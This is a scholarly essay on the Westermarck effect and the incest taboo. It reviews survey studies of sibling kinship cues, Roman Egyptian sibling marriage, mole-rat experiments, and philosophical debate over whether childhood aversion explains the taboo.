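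Research on siblings who spent time apart might close this gap. Bevc and Silverman surveyed Canadians and found that siblings who had been apart for at least a year before the age of four were more likely to have had intercourse with each other, but no more likely to have had other kinds of sexual contact. They took this as support for a mechanism that specifically inhibits acts that can lead to pregnancy. Fessler and Navarrete find this idea odd, because a mechanism that allowed everything that normally leads up to intercourse would be a poor barrier to it. They also point out that sibling incest is more common in families with violence and discord, which Bevc and Silverman did not control for. Small children are presumably also sent away for a year more often in such families.

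Siblings who first meet as adults have usually spent none of their childhood together. In 1995, the psychiatrists Maurice Greenberg and Roland Littlewood reported that strong sexual feelings were common among people who sought counselling after meeting relatives they had lost through adoption. Westermarck would predict this, but the same result could appear even if such feelings were rare, because people seek counselling when something has gone wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 reunited people feel attracted to the relative, and that all 5 seek help, as do 5 of the other 95. Half of the clients would then report attraction, although only 5% of reunited people felt it. Clinical samples can show that siblings who grew up apart are sometimes attracted to each other. Measuring how often this happens would require following everyone who makes contact through an adoption register, including those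 whose reunions were uneventful.

### Brother–sister marriage in Roman Egypt

The hardest case for Westermarck comes from ordinary households in Roman Egypt. Census returns on papyrus survive from the first three centuries AD, and the historian Keith Hopkins drew wide attention to them in 1980. Roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the marriages recorded in them were between brother and sister. These couples were farmers and townspeople with no royal dynasty to protect, and many had children. Nearly all siblings in such households must have grown up together, so they met every condition for the aversion.

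Sabine Huebner suggested in 2007 that many of these husbands were not brothers by birth. A family without a son might have adopted a young man and married him to the daughter, and the couple would then have appeared in the census as siblings. Sofie Remijsen and Willy Clarysse objected a year later that husband and wife are often described in the returns as having the same father and the same mother. Huebner's proposal would solve the problem only if the adoptions took place late. A boy adopted in infancy would have grown up with his future wife, as in a minor marriage with the sexes reversed.

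If most of the couples were full siblings, as the returns appear to show, the strong version of the aversion hypothesis is hard to defend, because an aversion that reliably kept siblings apart would have prevented such marriages from becoming ordinary. The weaker version is compatible with them. Taiwanese couples accepted the marriages their families arranged and had children, even though the registers suggest that growing up together had put many of them off each other. Egyptian parents may likewise have married a son to a daughter regardless of how the two felt, perhaps to keep land in the family. A fertility deficit as large as the Taiwanese one would be hard to detect in so few damaged documents.

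Under that defence, the claim about feelings survives, but the feelings lacked some of their supposed effects. Brothers and sisters who found each other unappealing still married, generation after generation, and their neighbours tolerated it, so whatever aversion they had did not produce a prohibition.

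## How people come to treat someone as kin

Growing up together seems to lower attraction, but a shared childhood includes many things, such as meals, quarrels, a bedroom and the same adults, and researchers can't tell from marriage registers which of them matter. Lieberman and colleagues proposed that two features account for most of the effect. They tested this on people from ordinary families, whose siblings included full, half, step and adopted ones, and measured generosity towards siblings as well as sexual aversion.

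### A running estimate of relatedness

Selection should favour being generous to close relatives as well as not having children with them. A full sibling has a one in two chance of having inherited the same copy of a gene, so a gene that makes its carrier help siblings can spread through the siblings' children. Both behaviours depend on being able to tell roughly who is kin.

Take a girl of six whose mother has just had a son. On the model of Lieberman and colleagues, this is what happens in her:

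1. *Cue monitors* register evidence of kinship. One responds to maternal perinatal association, which is the sight of her own mother caring for a newborn. Another adds up coresidence, the years she and the boy live together while adults are still looking after them.
2. A *kinship estimator* combines the cues, giving more weight to the more reliable one.
3. The result is a *kinship index* for the boy. She has a separate index for every other person she knows well.
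4. The index feeds two sets of motives. A high value makes her readier to help him at a cost to herself, and makes sex with him repellent to her once she is old enough for the question to arise.

Her younger brother wasn't alive when she was a baby, so he never saw their mother nursing her. He has to rely on how long they have lived together, which was a fair guide among foragers because mothers kept their children near them until late adolescence. The model therefore predicts that the number of years together should matter a good deal to how younger siblings feel about older ones, but little or not at all to how older siblings feel about younger ones.

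### Whether a child could learn the cues

Lieberman and colleagues argue that a child could not learn the core cues to kinship without already knowing who its kin are, but adults could tell the child. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* gives three reasons why what adults say is unlikely to be the main source of this knowledge (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016).

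Children probably don't learn whom to treat as kin mainly from what adults tell them. Kin terms are loose. "Aunt" covers a parent's sister and an uncle's wife, and people call each other "brother" in churches and armies. Other animals recognise kin without words, and evolution is unlikely to have replaced a working mechanism with a less reliable one. Adults also have interests of their own. A mother with two sons by one man and a daughter by another is equally related to all three, and would like them to value each other as much as they value themselves. But each son is related to his brother by 1/2 and to his half-sister by only 1/4. If he valued each sibling as much as his mother wanted, he would help his half-sister more than selection favours.

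That works better for generosity than for sex. A mother also loses grandchildren if two of her children have unhealthy offspring together, so she has good reason to tell them truthfully whom to avoid. Although "aunt" may be vague, most families make clear to a child who its brothers are.

Another weakness of the argument about the list is that one unlearned cue would be enough. A child who could reliably pick out a few relatives could then notice what they had in common and use that to find others. And a child doesn't need to estimate relatedness at all if long familiarity simply dulls desire, as Havelock Ellis thought. So the argument makes it likely that *something* comes built in, but only data can show whether coresidence or the sight of a nursing mother is on the list.

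### The 2007 survey

More than 600 people, mostly of student age, answered questions about their siblings. Some reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated how disgusting they would find passionately kissing or having sex with a particular sibling, or ranked a sexual act with a sibling among other unpleasant events. Another group ranked 19 wrongs, including consensual sex between a brother and sister they didn't know.

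Lieberman and colleagues inferred the maternal cue rather than asking participants what they remembered seeing. They counted it as present if a participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother. The table shows how strongly years of living together correlated with each response. A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so an *r* of 0.41 corresponds to about 17 per cent.

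| Response | *r* with coresidence, maternal cue absent | *r* with coresidence, maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 (185 pairs) | 0.05 (102 pairs) |
| Sexual disgust, ranked | 0.33 (114 people) | −0.10 (129 people) |
| Sexual disgust, men's ratings | 0.24 (156 pairs) | −0.18 (90 pairs) |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 (47 people) | −0.01 (27 people) |

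As the model predicts, years of living together mattered only for people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn. These people needed some 14 to 18 years together to become as generous toward the sibling, and as averse to sex with them, as people who had seen this care.

Only older siblings can have had both cues, so Lieberman and colleagues used them to compare the two. Across 128 pairs, altruism towards a younger sibling correlated at 0.32 with the maternal cue and at 0.24 with coresidence. But the two cues also correlated with each other, at 0.66, so either might be borrowing its apparent effect from the other. A partial correlation removes the overlap. For the maternal cue it is

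(0.32 − 0.24 × 0.66) / √((1 − 0.24²)(1 − 0.66²)) = 0.22

and for coresidence it is

(0.24 − 0.32 × 0.66) / √((1 − 0.32²)(1 − 0.66²)) = 0.04.

Overlap with the maternal cue would account for nearly all of coresidence's 0.24 (0.32 × 0.66 = 0.21), whereas the maternal cue keeps most of its effect.

Moral opposition followed the same pattern in older siblings, with correlations of 0.31 for the maternal cue and 0.18 for coresidence. That comparison included only 30 people, however, and the 95 per cent interval around 0.31 runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.60. The estimate for the 47 younger siblings and others without the maternal cue is somewhat more precise, at 0.38 with an interval of about 0.10 to 0.60. These moral results are suggestive, but they would be weak evidence without the larger samples on altruism and disgust.

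The design is correlational throughout, because researchers may not reassign babies to different families. Stable, traditional or religious families might keep children at home longer and raise them to be generous and morally strict. Lieberman and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Coresidence did not predict how generous people thought they were in general, nor did it predict stricter judgments of wrongs unrelated to incest. Moral opposition to sibling incest rose with years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling but not a same-sex sibling (though that null result comes from another 30 people), while altruism rose equally with both.

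They also infer the estimator and the index from the pattern in the table. In people who had seen the mother with the baby, extra years together affect neither generosity nor disgust. If each cue acted on these motives directly, they argue, the effects would add up, and the extra years would still raise generosity. The same pattern in two quite different motives suggests that a single internal quantity affects both.

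A ceiling effect might explain part of this. Men gave the highest possible disgust rating for about 73 per cent of their sisters, and women were so uniformly disgusted that Lieberman and colleagues left their ratings out of the analysis. Ratings already at the top of the scale cannot rise with extra years of living together. Altruism had more room to vary, so the data on favours and kidney donation are better evidence for the cancelling effect.

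### Living together and knowing who is related

People also know who their siblings are, and this knowledge could explain every result in the table. A stepbrother typically joins the household late and leaves early, so people tend to live for fewer years with siblings they believe are unrelated to them. In the 2007 samples, the correlation between coresidence and belief about relatedness was between 0.64 and 0.71.

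Among people with older siblings, coresidence predicted sexual aversion better than belief did. It still correlated with all three measures of aversion, at 0.17 to 0.33, when belief was held constant, while belief had no reliable link with any of them when coresidence was held constant. Belief was the better predictor of altruism, with a partial correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for coresidence. This result fits the model poorly, because the same inputs should matter equally to both motives if one index governed them. Perhaps people's decisions about whom to help involve more deliberation than their sexual aversions do.

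The most direct test concerned people who knew that an older sibling was a step or adoptive one. Coresidence still correlated with altruism towards that sibling (0.38, 22 pairs) and with men's disgust (0.47, 16 pairs). Lieberman and colleagues conclude that cues such as coresidence override beliefs about relatedness when the two conflict. That would be a strong conclusion to draw from 16 pairs even if belief about genes were the only alternative explanation. But a family that raises a stepson for fifteen years also repeatedly tells its daughter that he is her brother, and norms of this kind could produce the same correlation.

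The length of coresidence also predicted three of the four measures better than the age at which it began, which counts against a fixed early period of imprinting. Lieberman later argued that the maternal cue explains why such a period seemed to exist in Taiwan, where mothers often nursed the adopted girl in front of her future husband. But a boy of eight can watch his mother nurse a baby as easily as a boy of five can, and yet in Wolf's figures couples with an eight-year age gap had markedly more children than couples with a smaller gap.

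### Six samples in four countries

Sznycer and colleagues repeated the altruism part of the study with students in California (twice), Hawaii, Belgium and Argentina, and with villagers on the Caribbean island of Dominica. The village had about 600 people, who mostly grew their own food. Relatives lived in clusters of houses, mothers commonly breastfed, and about a fifth of families included children by different fathers. The villagers said how willing they would be to nurse a sick sibling, hand over half their payment for the interview, or serve a sibling's jail sentence.

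Coresidence correlated with altruism at between 0.35 and 0.63 in five of the samples when the maternal cue was absent, but the correlation was zero or slightly negative in every sample when the cue was present. Argentina had the weakest correlation without the cue, at 0.19, which just missed significance. It was also the only sample in which each person answered about a single sibling. People who rate several siblings may exaggerate the differences between them, so the true effect could be nearer the Argentine figure. However, Sznycer and colleagues point out that the Argentine survey also had the crudest measure, a single question.

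One of the Californian samples looks much like the original. Its participants have the same age range, the same average age to two decimal places, and almost the same average total on the same two questions. If the two overlap, five of the six samples are new. Only the Belgian study also tested sexual aversion, and De Smet and others published those results separately.

The pooled results from California and Belgium show what the cues can and can't explain. Altruism is measured in standardised units, with zero as the average.

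| Sibling | Altruism if younger | Maternal cue present if younger | Altruism if older | Average years together if older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 96% | 0.15 | 14.4 |
| Half, same mother | 0.39 | 94% | −0.21 | 10.2 |
| Half, same father | −0.35 | 0% | −0.52 | 3.6 |
| Step | −0.56 | 0% | −0.84 | 2.3 |

People were as generous to a younger half-sibling who shared their mother as to a younger full sibling, but far less generous to one who shared their father. Genetic relatedness alone can't explain this difference, because half-siblings are equally related whichever parent they share. Generosity to older siblings rose and fell roughly with the number of years spent together.

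Seeing one's father with the newborn made no detectable difference. Fatherhood was always less certain than motherhood. Sznycer and colleagues cite estimates that 2 to 9 per cent of men in foraging populations unknowingly raise another man's child. People may therefore have evolved to give the father's presence little weight. But very few people had seen only the father with the baby, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

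Nobody has yet shown that seeing one's mother care for a baby is itself what makes people more altruistic towards that sibling. Across the Californian, Belgian and Hawaiian samples in the table, only 10 of the 385 people who shared a mother with a younger sibling lacked this maternal cue. Its effect is therefore almost impossible to separate from the effect of knowing that the baby is one's mother's. The cue still predicted altruism after Sznycer and colleagues controlled for degree of relatedness, but relatedness also predicted altruism after they controlled for the cue.

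### Surveys that found less

Sznycer and colleagues describe a Belgian study that supports the idea that living together increases disgust at incest. They report that De Smet and others recorded the activity of women's facial muscles as the women imagined sexual acts with a brother. The longer a woman had lived with an older brother, the more disgust her face showed.

Another study of women fits the model less well. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, Lespiau and Kaminski (2016) had 140 women in Toulouse read a story about consensual, protected sex between relatives. The characters were strangers to the reader, the reader's own sibling with a relative, or the reader herself. Disgust rose with the years a woman had lived with a sister, but not reliably with years lived with a brother, the reverse of what Lieberman and colleagues found for moral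 opposition. However, the two estimates are close, and their margins of error overlap heavily. Each unit of coresidence raised the odds of stronger disgust by 8 per cent for sisters and 3 per cent for brothers. The result is only weak evidence against the model, also because Lespiau and Kaminski did not separate women who had the maternal cue from women who lacked it.

Sexual behaviour between siblings provides a different kind of test. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* (Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,863 adults, mainly in North America and Germany, with at least one opposite-sex sibling. About 13 per cent reported some sexual contact with a sibling, which began at about age ten on average. The rate was higher among half-siblings and step-siblings than among full siblings. People who had lived in closer proximity to the sibling were somewhat less likely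 to report contact, but this association disappeared once the analysis included other risk factors, such as abuse by a parent.

That disappearance is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because the other factors included sexual interest in the sibling and disgust at sibling incest, the feelings through which proximity is supposed to act. Holding them constant removes the effect being tested. Babchishin and colleagues did find a small indirect effect, in which proximity is associated with less sexual interest and therefore less sexual contact.

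The result for the maternal cue is harder to dismiss. The cue had no association with sexual contact even before adjustment, and none among older siblings, for whom it ought to matter most. It was also unrelated to disgust. But the participants had volunteered online, and most of the contact they described took place in childhood, often out of curiosity. About half of the incidents met the study's definition of coercion, and a person's own aversion can't prevent what someone else forces on them. A mechanism that suppresses adult desire could therefore exist and have little effect on these figures.

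### Faces

Relatives tend to look alike, so resemblance is another possible cue. A person might compare others with themselves, or with a template drawn from known kin, most plausibly the mother. A template would suit a younger sibling, who could learn the mother's face while being fed and held by her and then recognise her features in an older brother. As Sznycer and colleagues note, the child must first have some other means of knowing whose face to use, so a learned cue can rest on an unlearned one.

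In experiments, the psychologist Lisa DeBruine used a computer to blend some of each participant's own features into strangers' faces. Participants trusted these faces more and cooperated more with the people they supposedly belonged to, but women found the male faces less appealing for a one-night stand. We would expect both results if resemblance raised a kinship index that increases altruism and reduces sexual attraction.

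A larger study with a similar method did not find that resemblance makes a face less sexually attractive. Holzleitner, Driebe and colleagues (2022), in *No increased inbreeding avoidance during the ovulatory phase of the menstrual cycle*, asked 199 women over several weeks to choose the more attractive or the more trustworthy face in each pair. Overall, the women chose faces resembling their own slightly more often, but resemblance had no clear effect when they judged men's attractiveness.

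The psychologists Chris Fraley and Michael Marks went further in 2010 and argued that resemblance attracts people until they realise it implies kinship. In their experiments, participants rated strangers as more sexually attractive after a subliminal glimpse of their opposite-sex parent, and also preferred faces blended with their own. The effect reversed when participants were aware of the implied relationship. Fraley and Marks concluded that people avoid incest because they are conscious of a taboo against it, much as Freud had supposed.

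Lieberman, Fessler and Smith replied in 2011 that existing evolutionary models could already account for these results. Their reply is reasonable about the kinship index. A stranger on a screen has never lived with the participant or been held by the participant's mother, so the index should be low, with little for resemblance to add to. A glimpse of a familiar face may also make the next face easier to process and so more pleasant. But the reversal is hard to explain for anyone who thinks beliefs hardly matter, and the preference for blended faces is evidence against resemblance being a strong cue. So are cases of siblings who meet as adults and fall in love despite looking alike.

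### Whether the aversion is a defence against inbreeding

A mechanism can reduce inbreeding even if it did not evolve to do so, as habit would on Ellis's account. The maternal cue was supposed to show whether the mechanism is habit or an adaptation.

The evidence on this point is weaker than the overall pattern suggests. In the 2007 study, people with the maternal cue were clearly more generous than people without it, but their sexual disgust was only slightly higher, and not significantly so on either measure. The comparison of the maternal cue with coresidence in older siblings covered altruism and moral opposition but not disgust. So the best support for the cue concerns helping, and Ellis had no theory about helping for it to refute.

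Some researchers have looked for evidence that the sexual aversion to kin is an adaptation by testing whether it strengthens on days when a woman can conceive, when it would do the most good. An earlier study of 48 women's phone records found that they called their fathers less often on those days. Holzleitner and colleagues found no change in women's responses to faces resembling their own, and their diary study found no drop in contact with male relatives. This removes one piece of support for the adaptation hypothesis but doesn't refute it, since a constant aversion would prevent inbreeding just as well.

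In 2021, Raïssa de Boer and colleagues pooled nearly 140 experiments on 88 animal species and found little general tendency to avoid kin as mates, although biologists often assume that inbreeding is harmful enough for most species to avoid it. A simple calculation shows why this tendency is weak. A child counts as 1/2 to a parent and 1/4 to an aunt or uncle, so it counts as 3/4 to somebody who is both. Let *d* be the proportion of offspring lost to inbreeding depression.

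- A female's child by an unrelated male is worth 1/2 to her. Her child by her brother is worth 3/4 × (1 − *d*), provided that he loses no other mating by it. Inbreeding pays her if *d* is below 1/3.
- To her brother, her child by another male is worth only 1/4, so inbreeding pays him if *d* is below 2/3.
- If the two form a lasting pair and give up other partners, each of their children is worth 3/4 × (1 − *d*) to either of them. Had they paired with outsiders, each would have had a child worth 1/2 and a niece or nephew worth 1/4, which also makes 3/4. Any inbreeding depression at all then makes the match a loss.

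Selection should therefore favour avoiding inbreeding in some species and tolerating it in others. Animals that leave home before they breed may never need to recognise a sibling. Humans form lasting pairs and often live near adult relatives, so they are among the species that would benefit from avoiding inbreeding, but the calculation can't show that they evolved to do so.

Damaraland mole-rats, burrowing rodents of southern Africa, have an even stronger reason to avoid mating with kin. Most stay in the family group as adults, and usually only one pair breeds. *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis* (Leedale, Vullioud and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that could not be done on people. The researchers moved pups to foster colonies at about nine days old and later formed 31 male-female pairs of four kinds: siblings reared together, siblings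 reared apart, unrelated animals reared together, and unrelated animals reared apart.

Animals reared together almost never mated, whether or not they were related. Animals reared apart did, and siblings among them mated as readily as strangers. Hormone levels showed the same split. They rose in 14 of the 15 females paired with an unfamiliar male, and stayed low in 15 of the 16 paired with a familiar one. Familiarity did all the work and genetic relatedness had no detectable effect. (Not every rodent is like this. Sznycer and colleagues describe ground squirrels in which sisters reared apart are less aggressive to each other than unrelated females are, apparently because they recognise a similar smell.)

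Two earlier experiments described by Leedale and colleagues complicate the comparison with imprinting. Mole-rat siblings mated readily after only five weeks apart, and unrelated adults that had spent two weeks near each other without physical contact did not mate afterwards. So in this species familiarity can wear off and can form in adulthood, much as Ellis would have expected of a habit. Yet it keeps relatives from breeding even though they live together for years. Ellis and Westermarck may not have been describing rival mechanisms, since selection could have produced a defence against inbreeding by strengthening an ordinary loss of interest in the familiar.

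## Why an aversion to childhood companions would become a rule about siblings

Damaraland mole-rats avoid mating with animals they know well, and they manage it without rules. People have rules as well as feelings, and the two don't quite cover the same cases. Williams (1995), in *Evolution, ethics, and the representation problem*, concluded from this difference that the aversion could not explain the taboo. His representation problem, set out in steps, runs roughly as follows:

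1. The aversion responds to people one grew up with.
2. The taboo forbids sex or marriage between siblings, wherever they grew up, and does not forbid it between unrelated companions.
3. A disposition can explain a rule only if the two have the same content.
4. Therefore the aversion does not explain the taboo.

Williams granted that the taboo fits the supposed *function* of the aversion, since both reduce inbreeding. But in a passage that Sesardic quotes, he replied that this doesn't explain how people came to forbid inbreeding explicitly. If the aversion had simply turned into a rule, it would have forbidden people to marry those they were brought up with.

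### What the aversion is about

The content of a rule is whatever people express when they state it. *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?* (Cofnas, 2020) defines the content of an instinct in a similar way. An instinct has one part that tracks something in the surroundings and another that produces a response, so its content can be stated as "I exhibit response R when faced with stimulus S". S is the cue itself, regardless of what it may have indicated in the past. For the Westermarck effect, R is sexual avoidance and S is a childhood companion.

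Some philosophers define content by function instead, so that a mental state represents whatever it evolved to track. On their definition, the aversion would be about siblings, and the mismatch would disappear. Cofnas sets this definition aside because evolutionary history plays no part in how people normally experience a feeling. That seems right here, since people can't base a prohibition on a function they don't know about.

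But "childhood companion" may be too crude a description of S. In Lieberman and colleagues' model, older siblings in effect use the cue "a baby my mother nursed". That picks out nearly the same people as "my younger brother or sister by the same mother", so the gap between cue and rule is small. The gap is wider for younger siblings, who lack this cue. The kinship index doesn't close it, because the index is an internal quantity that adjusts people's feelings, not a concept they can use in a rule.

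### Sesardic's reply

People are often wrong about what causes their feelings. A man who is irritable because he is hungry may sincerely believe that his colleague's voice is the cause. Sesardic thinks Williams overlooked this possibility. Saying that the aversion is "directed toward" childhood companions can mean either that a shared childhood produces it or that people experience it as being about a shared childhood. Westermarck's theory requires only that a shared childhood produces the aversion.

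Suppose a woman notices that the thought of sex with her brother repels her, and wonders why. The obvious explanation is that he's her brother, although on Westermarck's theory the cause is that she spent her first years with him. If most people choose the obvious explanation, any rule they base on their aversion will be about siblings. Because the rule fits their explanation, they won't notice that it doesn't fit the actual cause.

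Sesardic claims only that this could have happened. That is enough to answer Williams, who tried to show by conceptual analysis that it could not. Read (2014), in *Incest Taboos and Kinship*, infers from this account that the feeling leads to a rule through people's own interpretations, so the taboo is more than a pattern of behaviour that became official.

A survey of disgust provides some evidence that reactions to incest follow kinship categories. In *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*, participants read descriptions of sex between relatives and reported the most disgust for full siblings, less for half-siblings and the least for cousins. People would respond this way if they understood their own aversion in terms of kinship, but also if they had lived all their lives under rules that treat siblings more strictly than cousins, so the survey can't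 show whether the pattern of disgust or the rules came first.

### Why "sibling" would be the obvious category

Cofnas objects that Sesardic assumes part of what he needs to explain. "Brother" and "sister" are meaningful categories today, but perhaps only because societies have rules about brothers and sisters, including the rule against incest. To avoid this circularity, one has to imagine people before any such rules existed and ask which category they would have noticed first.

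Cofnas admits that "mother" and "offspring" would have been easy to recognise, because birth is conspicuous and mothers bond strongly with their children in all primates. People could easily have gone on to recognise "children of the same woman". But children in a foraging camp probably also grew up close to other women's children, and some of those friendships may have produced as much aversion as a bond between siblings born many years apart. "Someone I grew up with" could then have become an important category, and he sees no obvious reason why it didn't.

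His evidence for weak aversion between widely spaced siblings is not strong. He cites Taiwanese couples in which the husband was at least nine years older, but the fertility figures for those couples are erratic. He also cites the finding that sibling altruism depends on years spent together, but Lieberman and colleagues found this only in people without the maternal cue.

Evidence from other primates doesn't settle which category comes first either. The anthropologist Joan Silk has written that primates are aware of kinship between other members of their group. Cofnas replies that the studies she reviews show only that primates bond with individuals they knew early in life and notice similar bonds between others. Captive foster mothers readily accept unfamiliar infants, sometimes of another species, which would be surprising if these mothers had a concept of offspring.

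There are two better reasons to think that "sibling" was available. The circle closes only if the category owes its importance to the incest rule itself. A mother who feeds three children from one pot has reason to expect them to share, and a dead man's tools have to go to somebody, so people could have needed a word for siblings before anyone thought of regulating sex. Rules also need boundaries that neighbours can check. "Grew up together" is a matter of degree, and a dispute about whether four years in the same camp is enough would have no clear answer. Whether two people have the same mother is a yes-or-no question, and in a small camp everybody knows the answer. (The same father is harder to be sure of, so this explains a rule about maternal siblings better than one about paternal siblings.)

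The point about boundaries also counts against the premise that a disposition can explain a rule only if both are about the same thing. Many countries forbid people under 17 or 18 to drive. Worry about immature drivers explains the law, even though the law is about age and some 30-year-olds are less mature than some 16-year-olds. Lawmakers use age because it tends to go with maturity and is easy to verify. People uneasy about sex between those raised together might make a rule about siblings for the same reasons, without being mistaken about the cause of their unease.

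A weaker version of Williams's premise survives, which is that anyone who derives a rule from a feeling with different content must explain how the content changed. It isn't enough to say, as Westermarck did, that the aversion "displays itself" in custom and law. Cofnas seems to accept this weaker version at one point, where he writes that if a disposition is responsible for a norm with different content, it did not become that norm simply by being formalised.

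### Aversion without a taboo

The anthropologist William Durham objected on empirical grounds. The three best-known cases of reduced attraction between childhood companions come from Israel, Taiwan and Lebanon, and he argued that the aversion did not lead to moral disapproval in any of them. One exception would be tolerable, but the lack of disapproval in all three cases suggests that the aversion does not produce taboos.

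Sesardic answers that only cases without a taboo could be cited as evidence for Westermarck. If a taboo had been present, critics would have said that it caused the aversion. He compares this with the claim that near-death experiences are usually followed by death. Everyone who reports such an experience has survived, but that doesn't refute the claim, because those who died can't report theirs.

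Sesardic is right that the three cases are nearly useless as evidence against the expression hypothesis because of how researchers selected them. But they are equally useless as evidence for it, and so are the many societies that have both an aversion and a taboo, since either could have produced the other. (Several observers also did report disapproval in the kibbutzim.) Sesardic's two replies leave the expression hypothesis possible but almost untested.

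### Wilson's version, based on care

Some researchers have looked for a better-supported explanation of the aversion by studying other primates. In *Incest, Incest Avoidance, and Attachment* (2019), the philosopher Robert Wilson proposes that the aversion comes from *care-based attachment*, the bond that forms through years of feeding, comforting, grooming, protection and play. He argues that humans share with other primates a disposition to feel sexual inhibition or indifference towards anyone with whom they formed such a bond when either was a child.

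The attachment explanation covers parents and children as well as siblings. A theory about children who grow up side by side does not apply to a father and daughter, although sexual abuse by adult relatives is the form of incest that clinicians most often worry about. The attachment explanation also allows the inhibition to be one-sided, if only one of the two people formed the attachment. Wilson expects men who were absent during a girl's early years, such as many stepfathers, to be less inhibited towards her, and says that figures on abuse are consistent with this. The figures support the explanation only modestly, because stepfathers differ from fathers in other ways too.

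The argument from primates goes in steps:

- In species throughout the primate order, mothers and their grown offspring tend to avoid mating. Wilson takes this to be a homologous trait, one that species share because they inherited it from a common ancestor.
- Young that depend on the same mother for years also play, huddle and protect each other, and so become attached. He thinks the resulting inhibition between maternal siblings is homologous only among chimpanzees, bonobos and humans.
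- Fathers come in only where males stay with their young, as in gibbons, marmosets and gorillas. Any inhibition there would have evolved separately.

Wilson's argument doesn't depend on any claim about the harm of inbreeding. If Wilson is right, Lévi-Strauss was badly mistaken to declare it certain that great apes make no sexual distinction between relatives and others. Human taboos can't have created an avoidance that is older than human culture. The evidence is weaker for siblings than for mothers and sons, partly because in nearly all primate species one sex leaves the group at maturity, so many adult siblings never have the opportunity to mate.

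Wilson, in *Rethinking Incest Avoidance*, argues that the primate evidence also makes it more likely that the aversion gave rise to the taboo, because it rules out the main competing view, in which the taboo came first and created the aversion. But the two might have arisen independently. Wilson's version fits the taboo better by including parents, but he acknowledges that it makes the representation problem worse in one respect, because attachment is a feeling and the taboo binds siblings whether or not they get on.

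### How far the rules vary

The argument so far has assumed that sibling sex is taboo, but rules about incest differ enormously, and Cofnas says that no specific prohibition occurs in every society. Brothers and sisters married each other in ordinary households in Roman Egypt. Zoroastrians practised marriage between siblings, and between parents and children, for about 1,500 years, and their religious authorities strongly encouraged it. Other societies forbade sibling marriage but exempted the ruling family.

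At the other extreme, rules often extend far beyond the household. The encyclopedia entry *Incest/Inbreeding Taboos* lists grandparents, aunts, uncles, nieces, nephews and first cousins among the relatives typically included, and in societies organised by clans the ban may cover most of the clan. Many of these people have never shared a home. Read, following Durham, notes that Westermarck's appeal to association doesn't explain why the rule extends to them. It also doesn't explain why the rule covers the whole clan in one society but excludes even first cousins in another.

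Many traditional societies had no stated rule about siblings, according to a comparison of 129 societies that Cofnas cites, Thornhill's *An evolutionary analysis of rules regulating human inbreeding and marriage* (1991). Much like Frazer, Thornhill starts by asking why people would forbid what they already avoid. She suggests that the rules mainly regulate cousins and in-laws. In her account, rules about in-laws protect husbands against raising other men's children. Rules against cousin marriage prevent families from concentrating wealth and power, which would threaten rulers in stratified societies and the rough equality of men in egalitarian ones. Her comparisons supported all three hypotheses.

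A society with no rule against sex between siblings may have tolerated it, or may have found it so rare or unthinkable that nobody bothered to forbid it. Wilson compares it with parents eating their children, which few societies specifically forbid but which would horrify people everywhere. He tentatively suggests that there may be no incest taboo as such, only general rules about sex, the treatment of family members and marrying outside the group. If so, Williams's mismatch disappears, because there is no separate sibling rule for the aversion to match. This goes too far as a general claim, since many legal codes explicitly list brothers and sisters. But Wilson's comparison does raise a problem for Westermarck. People have the least need for a rule where the aversion is strongest, so a strong aversion could even make a stated rule less likely.

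### Whether rival explanations fit better

Other explanations of the taboo face the same question about content. Each would produce a somewhat different rule if it worked alone.

| Source of the rule | Siblings raised apart | Unrelated people raised together | In-laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to childhood companions | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Observed harm to children | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
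| Unity of the household | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if they live together |
| Alliances with other families | Forbidden | Depends on whether the family counts them as its own | Allowed |
| Actual rules | Usually forbidden | Vary | Often forbidden |

**Harm to children.** The psychiatrist Roger Burton suggested in 1973 that people noticed what happened to the children of close relatives and made rules accordingly. There is no representation problem here for siblings, because the harm depends on relatedness, just as the rule does. The theory also gives people a reason to care about their neighbours' conduct, since a disabled child could burden a whole band. (A private aversion gives no such reason, which is Wolf's moralization problem.)

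Durham looked for such beliefs in descriptions of 60 cultures. In 40 of them, people said incest would have bad consequences. These were social punishment, most often death, in 29 cultures and supernatural punishment in 16, with both in five. He found the idea that incest produces "bad stock" in 20 of the 60. Cofnas thinks the true number is higher, because Durham found the idea more often in cultures that ethnographers had described in more detail.

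These beliefs might have come after the rule, however. In 16 of the cultures, people also expected supernatural punishment, commonly disease or death, and people who already condemn something readily believe that it leads to misfortune. For example, in the late sixth century Pope Gregory I defended the ban on cousin marriage by saying that experience showed the children of such marriages could not thrive. Cofnas thinks people knew the reason for this rule and later forgot it. But the extra risk to cousins' children is fairly small, so Gregory's claim went well beyond what experience could have taught him. Some historians think the Church wanted the ban so that more people would die without heirs and it would inherit their property.

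Wilson doubts that people could have noticed the harm. If siblings avoid sex with each other, they have too few children together for anyone to see a pattern, and although cousins have more, the harm to their children is too slight. To take invented numbers, if 40 per cent of all children in a band died before adulthood, and 60 per cent of the children of sibling couples did, one would expect three deaths instead of two among five children of sibling couples, but there would be a 32 per cent chance of two or fewer. People would also have to know who the father was, which the couple had strong reason to hide. Still, a few strikingly deformed babies could create a lasting belief in the harm, whatever the statistics. Wilson notes that Durham himself thought the theory better at explaining how taboos last than how they began.

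Durham also found that small populations whose members marry among themselves tend to have less extensive taboos. In such populations more children inherit two copies of a harmful recessive allele. When these children die without reproducing, the alleles disappear with them, so inbreeding becomes less dangerous. Perhaps people relaxed their rules as the danger fell. A simpler explanation is that a village of a hundred people can't forbid marriage between second cousins without leaving many of its members single.

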